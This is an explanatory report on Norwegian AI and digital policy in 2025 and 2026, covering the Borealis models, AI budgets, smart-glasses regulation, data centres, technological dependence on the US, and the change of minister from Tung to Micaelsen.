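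The culture ministry is responsible for language models because the National Library makes them. On 10 August 2026 the library launched Borealis 2.0, the first models in Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written forms of Norwegian, to be trained on copyrighted Norwegian newspapers. The state pays private publishers NOK 45 million a year for the right to use the newspapers' text, according to *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026). That is about as much as the government wants to spend on all of KI Norge in 2027.

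The library built the models by further training Gemma, a family of models that Google makes freely available, on Norwegian text. Its IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, said at the launch that this was necessary if Norway was to have a chance. The method is much cheaper than training a large model from scratch, but it leaves the library dependent on an American company for the base models. The models are small enough that Nygård-Hansen ran one on an ordinary laptop, and a hospital or municipality could likewise run one on its own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

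The computing power for Borealis comes from Sigma2, the state-owned company that runs the national supercomputers (Sigma2, *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it*, 2026). Sigma2 works with the Research Council and four universities, so this too falls mainly under the research minister. In 2024 the Research Council found that demand for computers suited to AI was growing far faster than supply. Sigma2 has since acquired the supercomputer Olivia, which the government says has 17 times the country's previous capacity. In November 2025, during a visit by Tung, the company opened an "AI factory" around Olivia to make AI more accessible (Sigma2, *KI-fabrikken*, 2025).

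Commercial data centres are another possible source of capacity, and the digital ministry published a strategy for them in 2025. Private companies build most of these centres and rent them to customers anywhere in the world, whereas Olivia exists to serve Norwegian users. A new commercial centre increases the computing capacity in Norway, but a Norwegian university or agency benefits only if it pays for a share.

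### AI in the 2026 and 2027 budgets

Tung's own ministry set aside much less for AI in 2026. KI Norge's NOK 10 million was a new budget line, and the NOK 4.8 million for the sandbox was an increase. The NOK 2 million for Kunnskapsassistenten came from the ministry's general fund for special expenses. So did up to NOK 3 million for AI work in the ministries, which Tung's ministry approved in *Supplerande tildelingsbrev nr. 1 2026* (2026). The four items total just under NOK 20 million, about a quarter of it from money the ministry already had.

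For 2027 the government proposed just over NOK 120 million for AI measures, less than a month after Micaelsen took over. Rognsvåg (2026), in *Vil bruke 120 millioner kr på KI-tiltak og ny helsechat*, lists them:

| Purpose | NOK million |
|---|---|
| Safety work and model evaluation in KI Norge | 30 |
| A shared foundation for generative AI in the public sector | 25 |
| Extra money for using AI in the ministries | 21.3 |
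| A public chatbot for health advice | 20 |
| Generative AI to speed up licensing at NVE, the energy and water regulator | 20 |
| Negotiating AI contracts for the state | 5 |

Three-quarters of the money would help the state use AI, and the rest would pay for KI Norge's safety work. The health chatbot falls within the health minister's portfolio and the licensing project within the energy minister's. For comparison, the government proposed NOK 2.2 billion for digitalisation measures as a whole (Seglsten, 2026, *Bruker 2,2 milliarder på digitaliseringstiltak*).

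The industry association TEK Norge called the AI money puny beside the government's ambitions. Jørgenrud (2026) reports in *Tek Norge om statsbudsjettet* that the association's chief executive, Øyvind Husby, praised the increase for KI Norge but criticised the lack of support for digital change in private companies. TEK Norge's members would benefit from such support, but Husby is right, since none of the six items is a grant to business. Haraldsen makes a similar complaint about the 2024 strategy, which he says hardly mentions companies. His complaint is too harsh on the strategy, which has an innovative business sector as one of its five priority areas, but it fits the 2027 proposal fairly well.

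Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg rejected the word "puny", saying that the aim was to spend where the government expected a large effect, not to spend as much as possible. That defence is reasonable if the projects work, but the health chatbot shows how uncertain this can be. In June 2026 Bodil Rabben, who is responsible for the residents' side of the national health website Helsenorge, said that a chatbot would need a lot of testing and might not be the best product. She could not say when one would be ready. By the end of September the government was promising the chatbot for 2027.

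## What Tung said about AI risk, regulation and technology companies

Tung saw AI chiefly as an opportunity, and she relied on common European rules to make it safe. Before a summit in Paris in February 2025, she said that Norway would "take advantage of the opportunities offered by AI" while ensuring that AI's development upheld democratic values and basic rights, according to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* (2025). She also hoped that AI would let the state use its people where it needed them most, which assumes that the state will still need them.

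She was most concrete about the risks to privacy, which she discussed in relation to Meta in 2024 and camera glasses in 2026. Children were a large part of her programme in Paris, and by 2026 she was also warning about dependence on foreign technology companies. She left some risks to colleagues. In May 2025 she answered a set of proposals in the Storting on digital security, one of which asked for a public education programme on disinformation and algorithmic manipulation (Stortinget's *Innst. 433 S* (2025)). The culture minister answered that one.

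### Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to start training an AI model on European users' public posts, pictures and comments on 26 June 2024. The Norwegian Green Party (MDG) considered this illegal. Its spokesperson Torkil Vederhus said in Digi.no's *MDG ønsker midlertidig forbud mot nye Facebook-regler i Norge* that people had posted pictures to share them with friends. He thought an objection form was not enough and Meta should ask for users' consent. He wanted a temporary ban imposed before the start date and said his party would ask Tung in the Storting what she would do to stop Meta.

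Meta postponed the plan on 14 June. In Inside Telecom's *Meta utsetter omstridt KI-praksis i Europa*, Tung called the postponement wise and said it showed that Norway's engagement had produced results. She planned to ask Meta at a meeting the following Monday how long the pause would last, and she expected the company to give users "a real and simple choice".

Meta, however, attributed the pause to a request from the Irish data protection authority on behalf of European regulators. The Norwegian Consumer Council and the Austrian privacy organisation noyb had both complained about the plan, and the council's director said Meta would not have paused without massive pressure. Norwegians may therefore have contributed to the pause, but Tung's meeting cannot have, because Meta paused the plan before the meeting took place.

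The pause lasted ten months. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts and comments by adult users in the EU, but not on private WhatsApp messages, according to Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). Datatilsynet believed that the plan also covered Norway but found Meta a little unclear about this (Digi.no's *Datatilsynet bekymret over Meta-trening av KI-modeller i Europa*). Tung's call for a real and simple choice had not settled the central disagreement over whether Meta should need people's consent before using their posts. Vederhus wanted that requirement, but an easy way to opt out might also count as a simple choice.

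### Paris and Stavanger

The AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 brought together about 1,000 people from governments, companies and other organisations, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Tung's programme listed panel discussions with the president of the European Commission, among others. She was also to attend a workshop on AI and child development and visit Google's AI hub, where the topic was the Children Online Protection Lab. She was to join a Norwegian business delegation on a visit to Mistral AI, a French developer of language models and one of the few European alternatives to the American companies.

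Tung said that Norwegian participation in international discussions of AI was "more important than ever". There is good reason for this view, since Norway adopts EU rules without a vote on them. Six weeks after the summit, she announced KI Norge and her timetable for the AI law.

Norway has more influence over the technical standards that support the AI Act. The act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, which national standards bodies, including Norway's, help write. A provider that follows a standard the EU has recognised for this purpose can presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement.

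The European committee that writes the AI standards met in Stavanger in 2025, and Tung spoke at a seminar held alongside it. The host was Havtil, which regulates safety in Norway's offshore industry. She called standards "a strategic tool" for meeting the act's requirements. Havtil's Finn Carlsen said that without common standards, companies might adopt AI systems that make accidents more likely. Standards Norway used the occasion to invite companies, public bodies and researchers to join the work. The standards took longer than planned, which is partly why the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

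### The glasses with a camera and AI

Tung changed her mind most clearly about smart glasses, especially Meta's, which combine a camera and a microphone with an AI assistant. At the end of June 2026, Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party (SV), called for a ban on glasses that can film people in the street or on the beach because she feared they would create a surveillance society.

Tung first saw Meta's glasses when the newspaper Klassekampen interviewed her about the proposal to ban them. Nag (2026) reported in *Tung sier nei til brilleforbud* on 9 July that she had ruled out a ban "on my watch". "We cannot ban everything we don't like," she said, according to ABC Nyheter's *Tung* (2026). She relied on existing law, as she did over the delayed AI law, and said that anyone who used the glasses illegally should answer for it.

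The commentator Nygård-Hansen (2026) objected to that argument in *Karianne Tung har snudd, men Meta har tiden på sin side*, because criminal law is little help to people who never discover that someone has filmed them. He added that, according to Datatilsynet, the GDPR does not normally cover what individuals do with the glasses in private life. Similarly, the AI Act places duties on the manufacturer, but its duties for users do not apply to purely personal activities.

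Tung also said that people can misuse a knife or a phone just as they can misuse the glasses. Nilsen (2026), the editor-in-chief of Teknisk Ukeblad, replied in *Karianne Tung ser verden gjennom rosenrøde Meta-briller* that Norway does ban carrying knives in public. Threats and assault were already illegal when the Storting introduced that ban in 1993, but the ban lets the police take a knife before anyone gets hurt. It has exceptions for work, outdoor life and other respectable purposes. Nilsen thinks a ban on the glasses could work the same way, with an exception for blind people, who can use them to read signs or identify colours.

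Nilsen's reply refutes Tung's comparison, though a ban on the glasses would be harder to enforce. Police can recognise a knife on sight, but smart glasses look much like ordinary glasses. A ban on selling them would also restrict trade in the single market, so the government would have to justify it under the EEA Agreement.

In early August Datatilsynet called on the Storting to consider halting sales of smart glasses. On 25 August Tung announced that she wanted stricter rules after all, because new technology was putting people's privacy under pressure. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Tung vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller*, she pointed to a trend of building AI, cameras and microphones into everyday things such as glasses, earbuds and caps. She promised to set up an expert group to propose rules and asked employers to decide whether to allow the glasses on their premises. The measures could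 include a ban on using the glasses to recognise strangers' faces in public, according to Le360's *Smart glasses could face tighter rules over privacy concerns* (2026).

Less than seven weeks earlier, Tung had said the law was good enough. She still had not accepted SV's ban. A ban on facial recognition would prevent the more specific harm of a stranger identifying someone by looking at them in the street. It might also be easier to enforce, because the authorities could target the manufacturer instead of every wearer.

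Nygård-Hansen welcomed the change but thought Tung had chosen the slowest method. The experts would advise the ministry, which would then study the advice, consult on "any" proposals, and draft rules, while more and more people bought the glasses. Business Today reported that Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council also welcomed the move and asked shops to stop selling the glasses until the law was clear. Tung left office 17 days after her announcement.

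### Data centres and the charge of cheerleading

*Meir av alt, raskare*, a profile in Klassekampen, noted in July 2026 that Tung's critics called her a cheerleader for American technology companies (Åsnes, 2026). Two weeks later, *Regjeringen Heiagjeng må komme med kraftigere datasenter-politikk* applied the label to the whole government (Nilsen, 2026).

Nilsen's main example was a very large data centre in Narvik that OpenAI, the Norwegian industrial group Aker and the data centre company Nscale announced in summer 2025. Tung's main message that day was "Congratulations and welcome to Norway!" According to Nilsen, the government had not required the companies to reuse surplus heat, employ Norwegian workers during construction, give Norwegian researchers computing time or pay extra tax. Nilsen admitted that this was not unique to Labour, since the Conservative prime minister Erna Solberg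 had welcomed Facebook's Oslo office just as warmly in 2016.

The dispute grew because data centres need so much electricity. They accounted for 2 per cent of Norway's consumption in 2025, and the energy regulator NVE says the share could reach 40 per cent within a few years. In July 2026 the Conservatives and SV both proposed requiring companies to get a state licence for a data centre.

In Digi.no's *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026), Tung rejected a licensing requirement for data centres, arguing that power shortages should be addressed through energy policy and that licensing might breach the EEA Agreement. She added that Norway already required data centres to register and had updated its regulations for them. This also answered the cheerleading charge, since it meant that the government did regulate the industry.

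The answer is only partly convincing. Nilsen acknowledged several measures, including stricter security requirements and a duty to study whether others could use the waste heat. But companies don't have to act on what they find. She also wrote that the authorities did not know whether every company that should have registered had done so, which weakens Tung's point about registration.

### Dependence on American technology

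The government also defended data centres as contributing to digital sovereignty, meaning Norway's control over the technology it depends on. Mímir Kristjánsson of the Red Party (Rødt) said the centres had nothing to do with sovereignty and helped large foreign companies establish themselves with subsidised Norwegian power.

An American decision in June 2026 strengthened his case. The US authorities removed all foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest AI tools overnight, citing national security, according to NITO, a Norwegian union for engineers and technologists. KI Norge's director, Hans Christian Holte, said this showed that Norway was vulnerable (Mehammer (2026), in *KI-stansen fra USA vekker suverenitetsdebatt*). More data centres in Norway would not have helped, because the US had restricted the models rather than the hardware. They could still store Norwegian data at home or run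 models that Norway controls.

A week later NITO, the union Tekna and the Norwegian Consumer Council gave Tung their recommendations. They wanted clearer guidance for public bodies that buy digital services, open source code as the standard in relevant purchases, and the ability to move data to another system when necessary. Tung agreed there was reason to raise the alarm about Norway's dependence on individual companies, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren roper varsku om tek-gigantenes overtak*.

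Her earlier answers to the Storting were more cautious. A 2025 proposal called for a plan to reduce Norway's technological dependence on the United States and China. In her letter of 8 May, Tung pointed to Norway's especially close cooperation with the United States and Britain (Stortinget, 2025).

By 2026 her ministry was writing more about alternatives, a subject that also concerned SV, the Greens and others. Proposals before the Storting included a publicly owned cloud service and purchasing rules that favoured open standards. In its reply, published by the Storting and apparently dated 6 March 2026, the ministry listed what Norway needed access to, from components and communication lines to cloud services and AI models. It wrote that Norway had to work with the Nordic countries, the EU and other partners to secure its freedom of action and get better alternatives.

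Tung could welcome American investment and also want alternatives to American suppliers without contradicting herself. A hospital, for example, can use an American cloud service and keep a tested plan for moving its data elsewhere. But this position requires clear priorities, especially when the alternative costs more, and the three organisations were still asking for clearer guidance in her last summer as minister.

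### Two verdicts on Tung

Computerworld Norway published two very different assessments of Tung within three days in September 2026. In *Takk for innsatsen, Karianne* (2026), the editor, Henning Meese, called her the clearest and most visible minister ever responsible for digitalisation. He praised her push for a more efficient public sector, her questions about dependence on large technology companies and her work on an age limit for social media.

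Meese acknowledges that Tung had little competition for visibility, since only a few of the ministers who have had this responsibility since 1996 attracted much attention. He also concedes that visibility is not an achievement in itself, because what matters is getting something done. But he argues that important questions about technology are debated politically only if the public knows who the minister is. The disputes about glasses and data centres support his argument, because Tung's blunt refusals gave her opponents something definite to argue against.

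Haraldsen agrees that Tung was clear in public debate but says she gave digitalisation no clear direction. In his view, she responded hesitantly to the geopolitical changes and the power of the technology companies, and sent unclear signals. That is a fair description of how she handled the glasses, although her policy on data centre licences was clear but unpopular with most parties.

Haraldsen's more serious criticism concerns the purpose of the ministry. The government had combined digitalisation and public administration in one ministry so that it could develop them together. DFØ had argued for years that the state needed new ways of organising and managing itself. He says Tung did not follow this up or make it part of her digitalisation strategy. Meese praises her for pressing for efficiency but does not name any reform of this kind.

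The two verdicts therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Tung explained the government's policy well and got people to debate it, but Haraldsen makes the stronger argument about results.

### What changed under Micaelsen

On the day Micaelsen took over, the commentator Viseth (2026) wrote in *Skal han sette på bremsene?* that the government had tried to be both a cheerleader and a roadblock for the technology companies. She asked whether the change of minister meant that Støre was now choosing between the two roles.

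Micaelsen sounded more sceptical. He stressed AI's negative sides and called AI glasses an *uting*, roughly "a bad thing". But Digi.no reported that he would not say the government should ban them, so he went no further than Tung had in August.

His policy on suppliers was also close to hers. In *IT-ministeren om «exit-strategi» og digital suverenitet* (Jørgenrud, 2026), he signalled more open source code, a wider range of public-sector suppliers and measures against lock-in to a single supplier. A week later he said that Norway should keep cooperating with the United States and its companies while Norway and Europe gained more freedom of action (Jørgenrud, 2026, *IT-ministeren*). The ministry had used much the same language under Tung.

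Micaelsen gave more attention to security. After a meeting on digital fraud with telecom companies and authorities on 25 September, he said that companies were reporting larger and more complex AI attacks. He said Norway and Europe therefore needed access to AI that could protect them against AI, which he called "a bit absurd" (Resvoll (2026), in *Digitaliseringsministeren etterspør KI som beskytter mot KI*). Participants at the meeting also celebrated a system that had blocked more than 100 million fraudulent calls since 2024, most of them while Tung was minister.

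The government had already drawn up the budget for KI Norge's safety work in 2027 when he took office, so the money did not result from his scepticism.

The policy on data centres did change. Skårderud reported in *Varsler innstramming i datasenter-politikken* (2026) that Micaelsen faced pressure from the Conservatives, the Red Party, SV and the Centre Party from his first day. By 30 September the government was preparing a white paper with stricter rules, while SV wanted to stop all new data centres until the rules were ready (Digi.no, *Regjeringen vil stramme inn regler for datasentre*, 2026). On 9 November Micaelsen and the energy minister, Terje Aasland, presented a plan for the licensing system that Tung had rejected in July. The ministry said in its announcement that the government wanted controlled growth and centres that were as useful to society as possible (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet,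 *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026).

The Labour Party's explainer *Norge trenger datasentre* says that requests for electricity and grid capacity for data centres far exceed what Norway can realistically build. Labour wants to prioritise critical services and make large consumers pay more of the costs they impose on the grid. It will also consider state ownership in especially useful projects.

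It is hard to know how much of this change Micaelsen caused, since the pressure had been growing before he arrived and work on the white paper was under way within three weeks. The licensing system was still a plan in December 2026. To introduce it, the government will have to deal with Tung's objection that it might breach the EEA Agreement.
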